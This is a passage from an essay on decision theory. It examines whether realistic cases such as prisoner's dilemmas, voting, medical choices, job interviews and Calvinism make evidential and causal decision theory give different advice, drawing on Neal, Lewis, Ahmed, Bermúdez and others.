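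This part of the paper is less convincing. Neal acknowledges that a CDT agent who expects to bet that the prediction was right, and chooses her boxes accordingly, doesn't seem to vacillate. She settles on whichever choice she initially thought the predictor expected. Neal doubts that first impressions should decide the matter, but a predictor only needs them to decide it often enough.

### Accuracy or mechanism

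According to Neal, you should take both boxes against a modestly accurate predictor and one box against a nearly perfect one. Nozick's intuitions also favour one-boxing more as accuracy increases, but Neal's advice depends on whether you might be the predictor's simulation, not on accuracy itself. In one of his examples, he would still take both boxes against a predictor that uses groups and is 94% accurate. He also mentions that a careless assistant might sometimes fill the boxes wrongly after an excellent simulation. If this reduced the accuracy to 70%, a CDT agent who might be the simulation would still expect to gain $199,500 by taking one box instead of both.

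*Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test*, a LessWrong post, makes a related point by replacing the superintelligence with a local PhD student who has somehow made 1,000 correct predictions. You might respond differently to the same record because you would imagine a different explanation for it.

If Neal is right, the 2010 commenter's procedure never creates a problem for CDT, because by the time the predictor is nearly perfect, your choice may be causing the box to be filled. But Neal goes straight from a predictor that knows only your group to one that creates a conscious copy of you. A predictor between these two might use a good but unconscious model of how you reason. You would know that you weren't the model, so CDT would recommend taking both boxes, while FDT would recommend taking one. Neal says he would treat an unconscious simulation like prediction by group, but he doesn't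 argue for this. The comparison with groups is weaker here, since the prediction would depend on your reasoning itself and not just on background you share with others. A supporter of FDT could therefore accept everything he says about groups and conscious simulations and still disagree with him about this predictor.

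## Whether the disputed cases occur in ordinary life

Neal's predictor could exist, but nobody is likely to build one. Anyone who wants to start from real situations would prefer a decision that people already face and on which EDT and CDT differ. The 2010 commenter's procedure can start from such decisions if they are common, but if there are none, it may never reach a new theory, because CDT will recommend the same choice as its rivals at every realistic step.

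Philosophers have proposed several possible everyday examples of the disputed cases, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, voting, decisions about health, and dealings with people who can read your character. Each is a disputed case only if your choice is still strong enough evidence to change EDT's advice after you take into account what you already know about yourself.

### Two Newcomb problems side by side

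The philosopher David Lewis thought that real cases were plentiful. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that each prisoner faces Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner in place of the predictor. In his version, each of us may take $1,000. From my point of view, the problem has three features:

1. I can take $1,000 or leave it.
2. I may also get $1,000,000, but nothing I do now affects whether I get it.
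3. I get the million if and only if you leave your thousand.

Newcomb's problem shares the first two features, but the third is replaced by the condition that I get the million if and only if someone predicts that I will leave my thousand. Lewis removes this difference in steps. The prediction doesn't have to come before my choice, as long as my choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as my million depends on some process whose result *could* be used to predict my choice. One such process is to make a replica of me, put it in a replica of my situation and see what it does. The replica doesn't have to be a good one, since even a poor one has some predictive power. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same situation, such as you.

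The third feature is a special case of what happens in Newcomb's problem. The same reasoning applies to you, which is why Lewis describes the Prisoners' Dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side.

Lewis was answering people who refuse to rely on intuitions about "goofball cases" that are unlike real decisions. He replied that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". He wasn't arguing for a new theory, though his reply sounds like what the commenter wanted. He would take the thousand however alike the prisoners were, for the same reason that he would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Someone who is sure that you should cooperate with a like-minded partner could use his argument to defend one-boxing, because the argument, if Lewis is right, shows only that the two problems have the same answer.

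### How alike the prisoners must be

Lewis averages two probabilities: that your partner will take the thousand if you take it, and that your partner will leave it if you leave it. With his payoffs, EDT and CDT disagree when this average is above 50.05%, as in Newcomb's problem. Below that, he accepts that you should take the thousand on either theory.

Other payoffs require much more similarity. Badici's *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (2023) describes a version in which each prisoner gets one year if both stay silent and nine if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten. Confessing saves you one year and your partner's silence saves you nine, so the threshold is (1 + 1/9)/2, or about 55.6%. If defecting gained you $1,000 and your partner's cooperation gained you $1,100, it would be about 95.5%. In ordinary dilemmas, your partner's cooperation is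 rarely worth a thousand times what you would gain by defecting, so the two of you usually have to be more alike than Lewis's prisoners do.

Howard Sobel pointed out in 1985 that it also isn't enough to be confident that you will both do the same thing. Suppose you are 99% sure that you will confess and, for unrelated reasons, 99% sure that your partner will. The chance that your choices match is then about 98%, but your choice tells you nothing about your partner's. Lewis's average handles this case correctly. The probability that your partner confesses if you confess is 99%, and the probability that your partner stays silent if you stay silent is 1%, so the average is 50%. Badici concludes that the prisoners have to reason alike, not just make the same choice.

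Neal explains how one person's choice could be evidence of another's. Alice and Sue are embezzlers who have each authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. At the last moment, each gets the chance to replace it with a payment of $1,000 to herself. Alice knows nothing useful about Sue except that they are the same sort of person, so her own choice is one more observation of how such people behave. Suppose that what she already knows is worth as much as having watched N of them choose. On Neal's model, her probability that Sue will cooperate is then higher by

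1/(N + 1)

if she cooperates herself than if she defects. An EDT agent cooperates if this difference, multiplied by $1,000,000, is more than $1,000. With these payoffs, she cooperates unless she has seen about a thousand people choose. With the prison sentences, she would confess after seeing more than eight.

Common cases are hard to find because the more often people face a particular kind of dilemma, the more they know about how others behave in it, and the less they learn about others from their own choice. The exception is someone with a special reason to think her partner reasons as she does, for example because they are identical twins.

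### Repeated dealings and strategic choices

In *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, Woodward (2006) objects that real-life prisoners' dilemmas are usually repeated. Countries deciding whether to put up trade barriers will deal with each other again, as will two firms competing on price. If a firm undercuts its competitor today, the competitor may undercut it tomorrow. A CDT agent therefore has a good reason to cooperate, and may make the same choice as an EDT agent.

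Woodward also argues that someone who faced Newcomb's problem many times would do better by taking only one box each time. Whether a CDT agent would do this depends on the predictor. If it learns from her past choices, taking one box today makes it more likely that tomorrow's box will be full. If it scanned her brain once before the first round and never looks again, she will take both boxes every time. Schmidt-Petri, in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2005), uses game theory to reach a similar conclusion, that taking one box is right if the game is repeated indefinitely and taking both is right if it is played once.

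Woodward's objection leaves Lewis's argument about the one-off dilemma intact, but it greatly reduces the number of real cases.

José Luis Bermúdez rejects Lewis's argument. He thinks that if you are highly confident your partner will choose as you do, you can't take seriously the two outcomes in which you choose differently, so you aren't in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Badici answers that Lewis's argument needs only slightly more than 50% reliability, which leaves all four outcomes open. Bermúdez also argues that the dilemma is a *strategic* choice, made against another chooser with preferences, while the predictor in Newcomb's problem is more like part of the environment. Neal calls this a dispute about terminology. That seems right, since Alice still has to decide what to do about the payment, and the right choice still differs between EDT and CDT.

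Neal thinks the dilemma better matches his impersonal problem, where one prediction covers everybody. Sue's choice is just as good a guide to what any other embezzler would do, so it isn't a prediction about Alice in particular. If embezzlers from a single population are paired at random, those who cooperate are on average $1,000 poorer than those who defect. Cooperators can do better on average only if there are several populations with different habits and people tend to meet partners from their own. Even then, Neal thinks Alice should defect, because she can't choose which population she belongs to.

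He suspects that people who are uncomfortable with this are reacting to the morals of the story. To exclude morals and self-interest, he has to assume that the two women don't care about each other, will never meet again, can't retaliate and have no reputation to protect. Few dilemmas have all these features, though dilemmas in general may be deplorably common.

### Voting

A large election avoids some of these problems, because other voters won't find out what you did or punish you for it. According to Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems*, voting is perhaps the most realistic Newcomblike problem, since a large electorate probably includes people similar to you. Your vote almost certainly won't decide the result, but your decision to vote may be a sign that others who share your views will turn out too. Arif Ahmed suggests that people may vote partly for this reason. An EDT agent counts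 such a sign in favour of voting, but a CDT agent doesn't.

A person's own vote can be a surprisingly strong sign of how others will vote. Neal considers a referendum that passes only if more than half of all eligible people vote yes. Suppose a supporter thinks she is a typical member of the electorate, and her knowledge of the others is equivalent to having seen 1,000 of them decide, with exactly half voting yes. Under the model used for Alice, her probability that the referendum will pass is about 51.3% if she votes and 48.7% if she stays at home. An EDT agent would vote if the trouble of voting were less than 2.5% of what she would gain from winning. In an electorate of a million, the chance that her own vote decides the result is only about 0.0025%.

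But this depends on a close race. If only 450 of the 1,000 had voted yes, her choice would change the probability by less than 0.02 percentage points.

Voters may also not have the motives this example needs. Neal cites Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), who showed that altruists can have a good causal reason to vote. In an electorate ten times as large, your vote is about a tenth as likely to decide the result, but ten times as many people benefit if it does. The expected benefit to everyone therefore stays about the same, and may be worth the trip to the polling station.

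*against newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) quotes other doubts from Bermúdez. He says loyalty and a sense of duty may make voting worthwhile whatever the result, in which case EDT and CDT agree. He is also not convinced that people generally treat their vote as a sign of how others will vote. Ahmed had cited a survey taken before a 1992 Canadian referendum, in which students who planned to vote yes expected a higher yes vote than students who planned to vote no did. Bermúdez replies that the yes voters may have wanted to join what they thought was the winning side.

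Neal adds a case in which treating your vote as a sign leads to strange advice. Suppose tolerant people tend to be liberal and conscientious people tend to be conservative. You are both tolerant and conscientious, and you support the liberal candidate. You think your decision about whether to vote is evidence of what other conscientious people will do, but not of what anyone else will do. An EDT agent should then stay at home, because voting would be a sign that more conservatives are going to vote. Neal finds this bizarre, and many people will agree. A supporter of EDT could reply that the beliefs in the story are bizarre too. Most people in this position would expect their decision to be most like those of other conscientious *liberals*.

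### Medical cases and the tickle defence

Medical cases once looked more promising than voting or the prisoner's dilemma, because common causes are ordinary in medicine and people largely agree about what to do in the smoking lesion case. The main reason to doubt that medical cases separate EDT from CDT is the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed in 1982.

Suppose 200 people in 1,000 have the lesion. It gives 90% of them an urge to smoke, which only 10% of other people feel. Of those with the urge, 80% smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. Both smoking rates are the same whether or not people have the lesion.

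| | Smokers who have the lesion | Abstainers who have the lesion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 52% | 8% |
| People with the urge | 69% | 69% |
| People without the urge | 3% | 3% |

If you knew nothing about yourself, smoking would be strong evidence that you were at risk of cancer. Once you know whether you feel the urge to smoke, smoking is no further evidence of that risk, so an EDT agent smokes. Eells used this argument to defend EDT, while others use it to deny that medical cases are Newcomb problems.

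Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, points out that the tickle defence assumes that the smoking lesion works by giving people a desire to smoke, and that they know what they desire. Bas van Fraassen questioned the first assumption by imagining a gene that affects whether people who intend to smoke actually do it. Ahmed answers that in that case you choose whether to *try* to smoke, and trying is no evidence of the gene. Schwarz agrees.

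The second assumption is more doubtful. Some philosophers think you couldn't apply EDT without knowing your own desires. Schwarz replies that EDT only requires you to choose the act with the highest expected utility given your actual beliefs and desires, and you might do that without being able to say what they are. Ahmed suggests that you would discover your desire while deliberating, since you would notice yourself becoming confident that you would smoke. Schwarz argues that this comes too late, because smoking is still bad news until you have made up your mind, and once you are certain that you will smoke, you have nothing left to decide.

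Bermúdez would say that someone who doesn't know her own desires isn't facing Newcomb's problem. He thinks the conflict between EDT and CDT has to be apparent to the person deciding, so she must know her own probabilities and utilities. Perhaps we should reserve the name for cases where she does. But EDT and CDT can still disagree about whether a woman should smoke when she is unaware of some of her desires, even if she doesn't notice the disagreement.

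The commenter's procedure works quite well for this case. We can start with a smoker who knows that she has the urge, and then gradually make the urge harder to notice. At first EDT and CDT both recommend smoking. Eventually smoking becomes evidence of the lesion again, and EDT recommends stopping. CDT recommends smoking throughout, and most people think that is right. So if building up from ordinary medical decisions counts against any theory, it counts against EDT.

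### Being read by other people

Soares argued in 2014 that Newcomblike problems are the norm whenever other people are involved. People's faces, posture, tone of voice and habits constantly reveal how they will behave, often unintentionally. Others use these signs to decide whether to hire them, lend them money or share a house with them. Somebody may therefore have acted on a forecast of your choice before you make it, and the perfect predictors in thought experiments only make this pattern easier to see.

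One of his examples is a job interview, with a job worth $100,000. A candidate who looks confident when she arrives will get the job whatever she does. A candidate who looks shy won't get it, and if she then acts boldly, people will laugh at her, which is as bad as losing $10. But people who are going to be timid in the interview tend to look shy beforehand. Once the interview has begun, being timid is never worse than being bold and might save $10, so CDT recommends it. If a candidate's appearance matches her later behaviour with probability R, then on average

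bold candidates get R × $100,000 − (1 − R) × $10

timid candidates get (1 − R) × $100,000

and the bold do better if R is above about 50.003%.

Soares accepts that a CDT agent who knew about the interview in advance would commit herself to being bold. She could practise, or take a friend's advice to stop calculating once she is in the room. He also mentions unreliable people he knows who blame bad luck when they can't keep a job. They too have a causal reason to change, because becoming reliable now will affect how they come across next month.

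Soares thinks that people usually handle such situations well because they care about honour, fairness and their reputations. He allows that these tendencies may have developed in small groups where people dealt with each other repeatedly, but points out that they still help when people meet only once. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for a new theory, because a CDT agent who cared about honour would keep her word too.

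The theories disagree only when reputation and guilt play no part, as with the shopkeeper, and the other person has already predicted what you will do. Parfit's hitchhiker meets these conditions once he is in town. A real traveller helped by a stranger in a foreign country might come close. Such cases are especially relevant to FDT, because EDT and CDT agents would both refuse to pay.

Soares also requires that you would have given off different signs if you had been going to act differently. If a correlation were enough, FDT would treat the smoking lesion like Newcomb's problem. And a traveller who sincerely meant to pay, but thinks of an excuse after reaching town, will already have shown the driver an honest face. We can only learn from experiments how often people's faces reflect their eventual choices rather than their intentions at the time.

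Governments may face a version of the same problem. Jack Spencer, reviewing Ahmed's 2018 collection *Newcomb's Problem*, lists monetary policy among the places where realistic cases might arise. Suppose a central bank would benefit from raising inflation whatever people expect, but people are good at forecasting what it will do and have already set their wages and prices accordingly. Raising inflation is then a sign that people expected it, which is worse for the bank. Bermúdez thinks the tickle defence applies here as well, since the bank knows its own preferences. Central banks also make such decisions repeatedly, so they have causal reasons to protect their reputations.

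### How well people predict each other

In 1993 Frank, Gilovich and Regan tested whether people can tell who will cooperate with them. Participants talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma. They could promise to cooperate, but nobody could enforce the promises. They predicted each other's choices better than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three similar studies, reanalysed the data from all known replications, and confirmed the result.

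People may be much worse at detecting defectors when they are just chatting, as the title of Manson, Gervais and Kline's 2013 paper, *Defectors Cannot Be Detected During Small Talk With Strangers*, indicates. There are also theoretical reasons to expect limits on detection. Manson and colleagues describe a possible evolutionary arms race in which some people become better at seeming trustworthy while others become more suspicious. Most people might then cooperate, while a few occasionally exploit them.

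If most players cooperate, someone who always predicts cooperation will usually be right, like Levi's unskilled predictor. An EDT agent needs to know how much more often people predict cooperation for cooperators than for defectors.

She also needs to know what her partner will do with the prediction. Let R be the partner's accuracy, taken as equal for cooperators and defectors. Suppose that he cooperates with probability s if he expects her to cooperate and with probability t if he expects her to defect. Her cooperating instead of defecting then raises the probability that he cooperates by

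(2R − 1) × (s − t)

With the prison sentences above, an EDT agent stays silent only if her partner's probability of staying silent is more than 1/9, or about 11 percentage points, higher when she stays silent than when she confesses. Suppose he stays silent 75% of the time when he expects her silence and 25% of the time when he expects her to confess. If he predicts her choice correctly 60% of the time, the difference is only 10 points, so she confesses. If he predicts it correctly 70% of the time, the difference is 20 points and she stays silent. A partner who confesses whatever he expects gives her no reason to stay silent, however well he can predict her choice.

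Modest skill at reading people can make EDT and CDT disagree, but it doesn't always. In the conversation before they choose, a CDT agent has good reason to make promises and seem friendly while her partner is still making up his mind. She differs from an EDT agent only in the final, private choice.

### Staged cases and sincere beliefs

Shafir and Tversky's 1992 experiment, in which most participants took one box, was closer to Newcomb's original problem. The program that had supposedly predicted their choices didn't exist. Schwarz thinks it is enough that the participants believed in the prediction, which he thinks they arguably did, but Ahmed disagrees.

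Schwarz's standard also lets in some people who have never visited a laboratory. Calvinists believe that God decided long ago who would be saved, and that nothing they do can change this. Resisting temptation may still be a sign that they are among the saved. As Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, points out, they face this choice even if their theology is wrong. A Calvinist who follows EDT has a reason to resist, while one who follows CDT has no such reason. (She may have others, such as wanting to obey God.)

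If beliefs are enough, we can create realistic cases fairly easily, by deception if necessary. But counting how many people take one box still can't tell us what it is rational to do. A supporter of EDT can say that Shafir and Tversky's one-boxers responded sensibly to good evidence. A causal theorist can say that they mistook evidence of winning for a cause of winning, or that some suspected a trick. With only about a dollar at stake, others may not have thought very hard. Even if we knew why each person chose as they did, we would still have to ask whether it was a good reason.

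### How many real cases are left

Part of the disagreement about how many real cases exist is verbal. Gallow explains that Bermúdez doesn't deny that voters and Calvinists face the choices described here, but denies that these are Newcomb problems because he uses that name only where EDT and CDT give different advice. Bermúdez thinks that in realistic cases you can find out everything readily available about the prediction before you choose, so your choice tells you nothing new. By contrast, Spencer reports that Robert Grafstein, another contributor to the 2018 collection, seems to think the world is full of Newcomb problems.

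Bermúdez challenges others to describe a real case in full, including how a rational person could have the probabilities that make EDT and CDT disagree. Neal presents his predictor as an answer. The case of Alice and Sue may be a simpler answer, since we can see exactly why Alice's choice is evidence of Sue's.

Bermúdez could reply that Alice will notice which way she is leaning before she decides, and that this already tells her most of what her choice would tell her about Sue. Neal quotes Ahmed's answer, which is that Alice and Sue may share a way of *deliberating*, and Alice can't know where her deliberation will lead until it is over. How much this answer helps depends on the payoffs. With a million dollars at stake against a thousand, EDT and CDT disagree if Alice's final choice changes her probability that Sue will cooperate by more than a tenth of a percentage point. With the prison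 sentences, the change would have to exceed 11 points. Introspection could easily remove the disagreement in the second case and leave it in the first.

Briggs holds in *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* that such cases are rare and often avoidable, and Alice's case fits this view well. If she cares about Sue's money even 0.2% as much as her own, a CDT agent in her place will leave the million-dollar payment alone. EDT and CDT would still disagree if Alice didn't care about Sue's money at all, but few people are like that.

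Ahmed also rejects most of the proposed cases. According to Schwarz, the only realistic ones Ahmed accepts are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Schwarz says neither cooperating nor defecting is obviously wrong. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to justify a new theory from ordinary life. People agree about the ordinary smoker, but their agreement can't decide between EDT and CDT because both theories give the same verdict. The two theories do disagree about a one-off dilemma between similar strangers, but there people have no shared judgement that could settle the matter.
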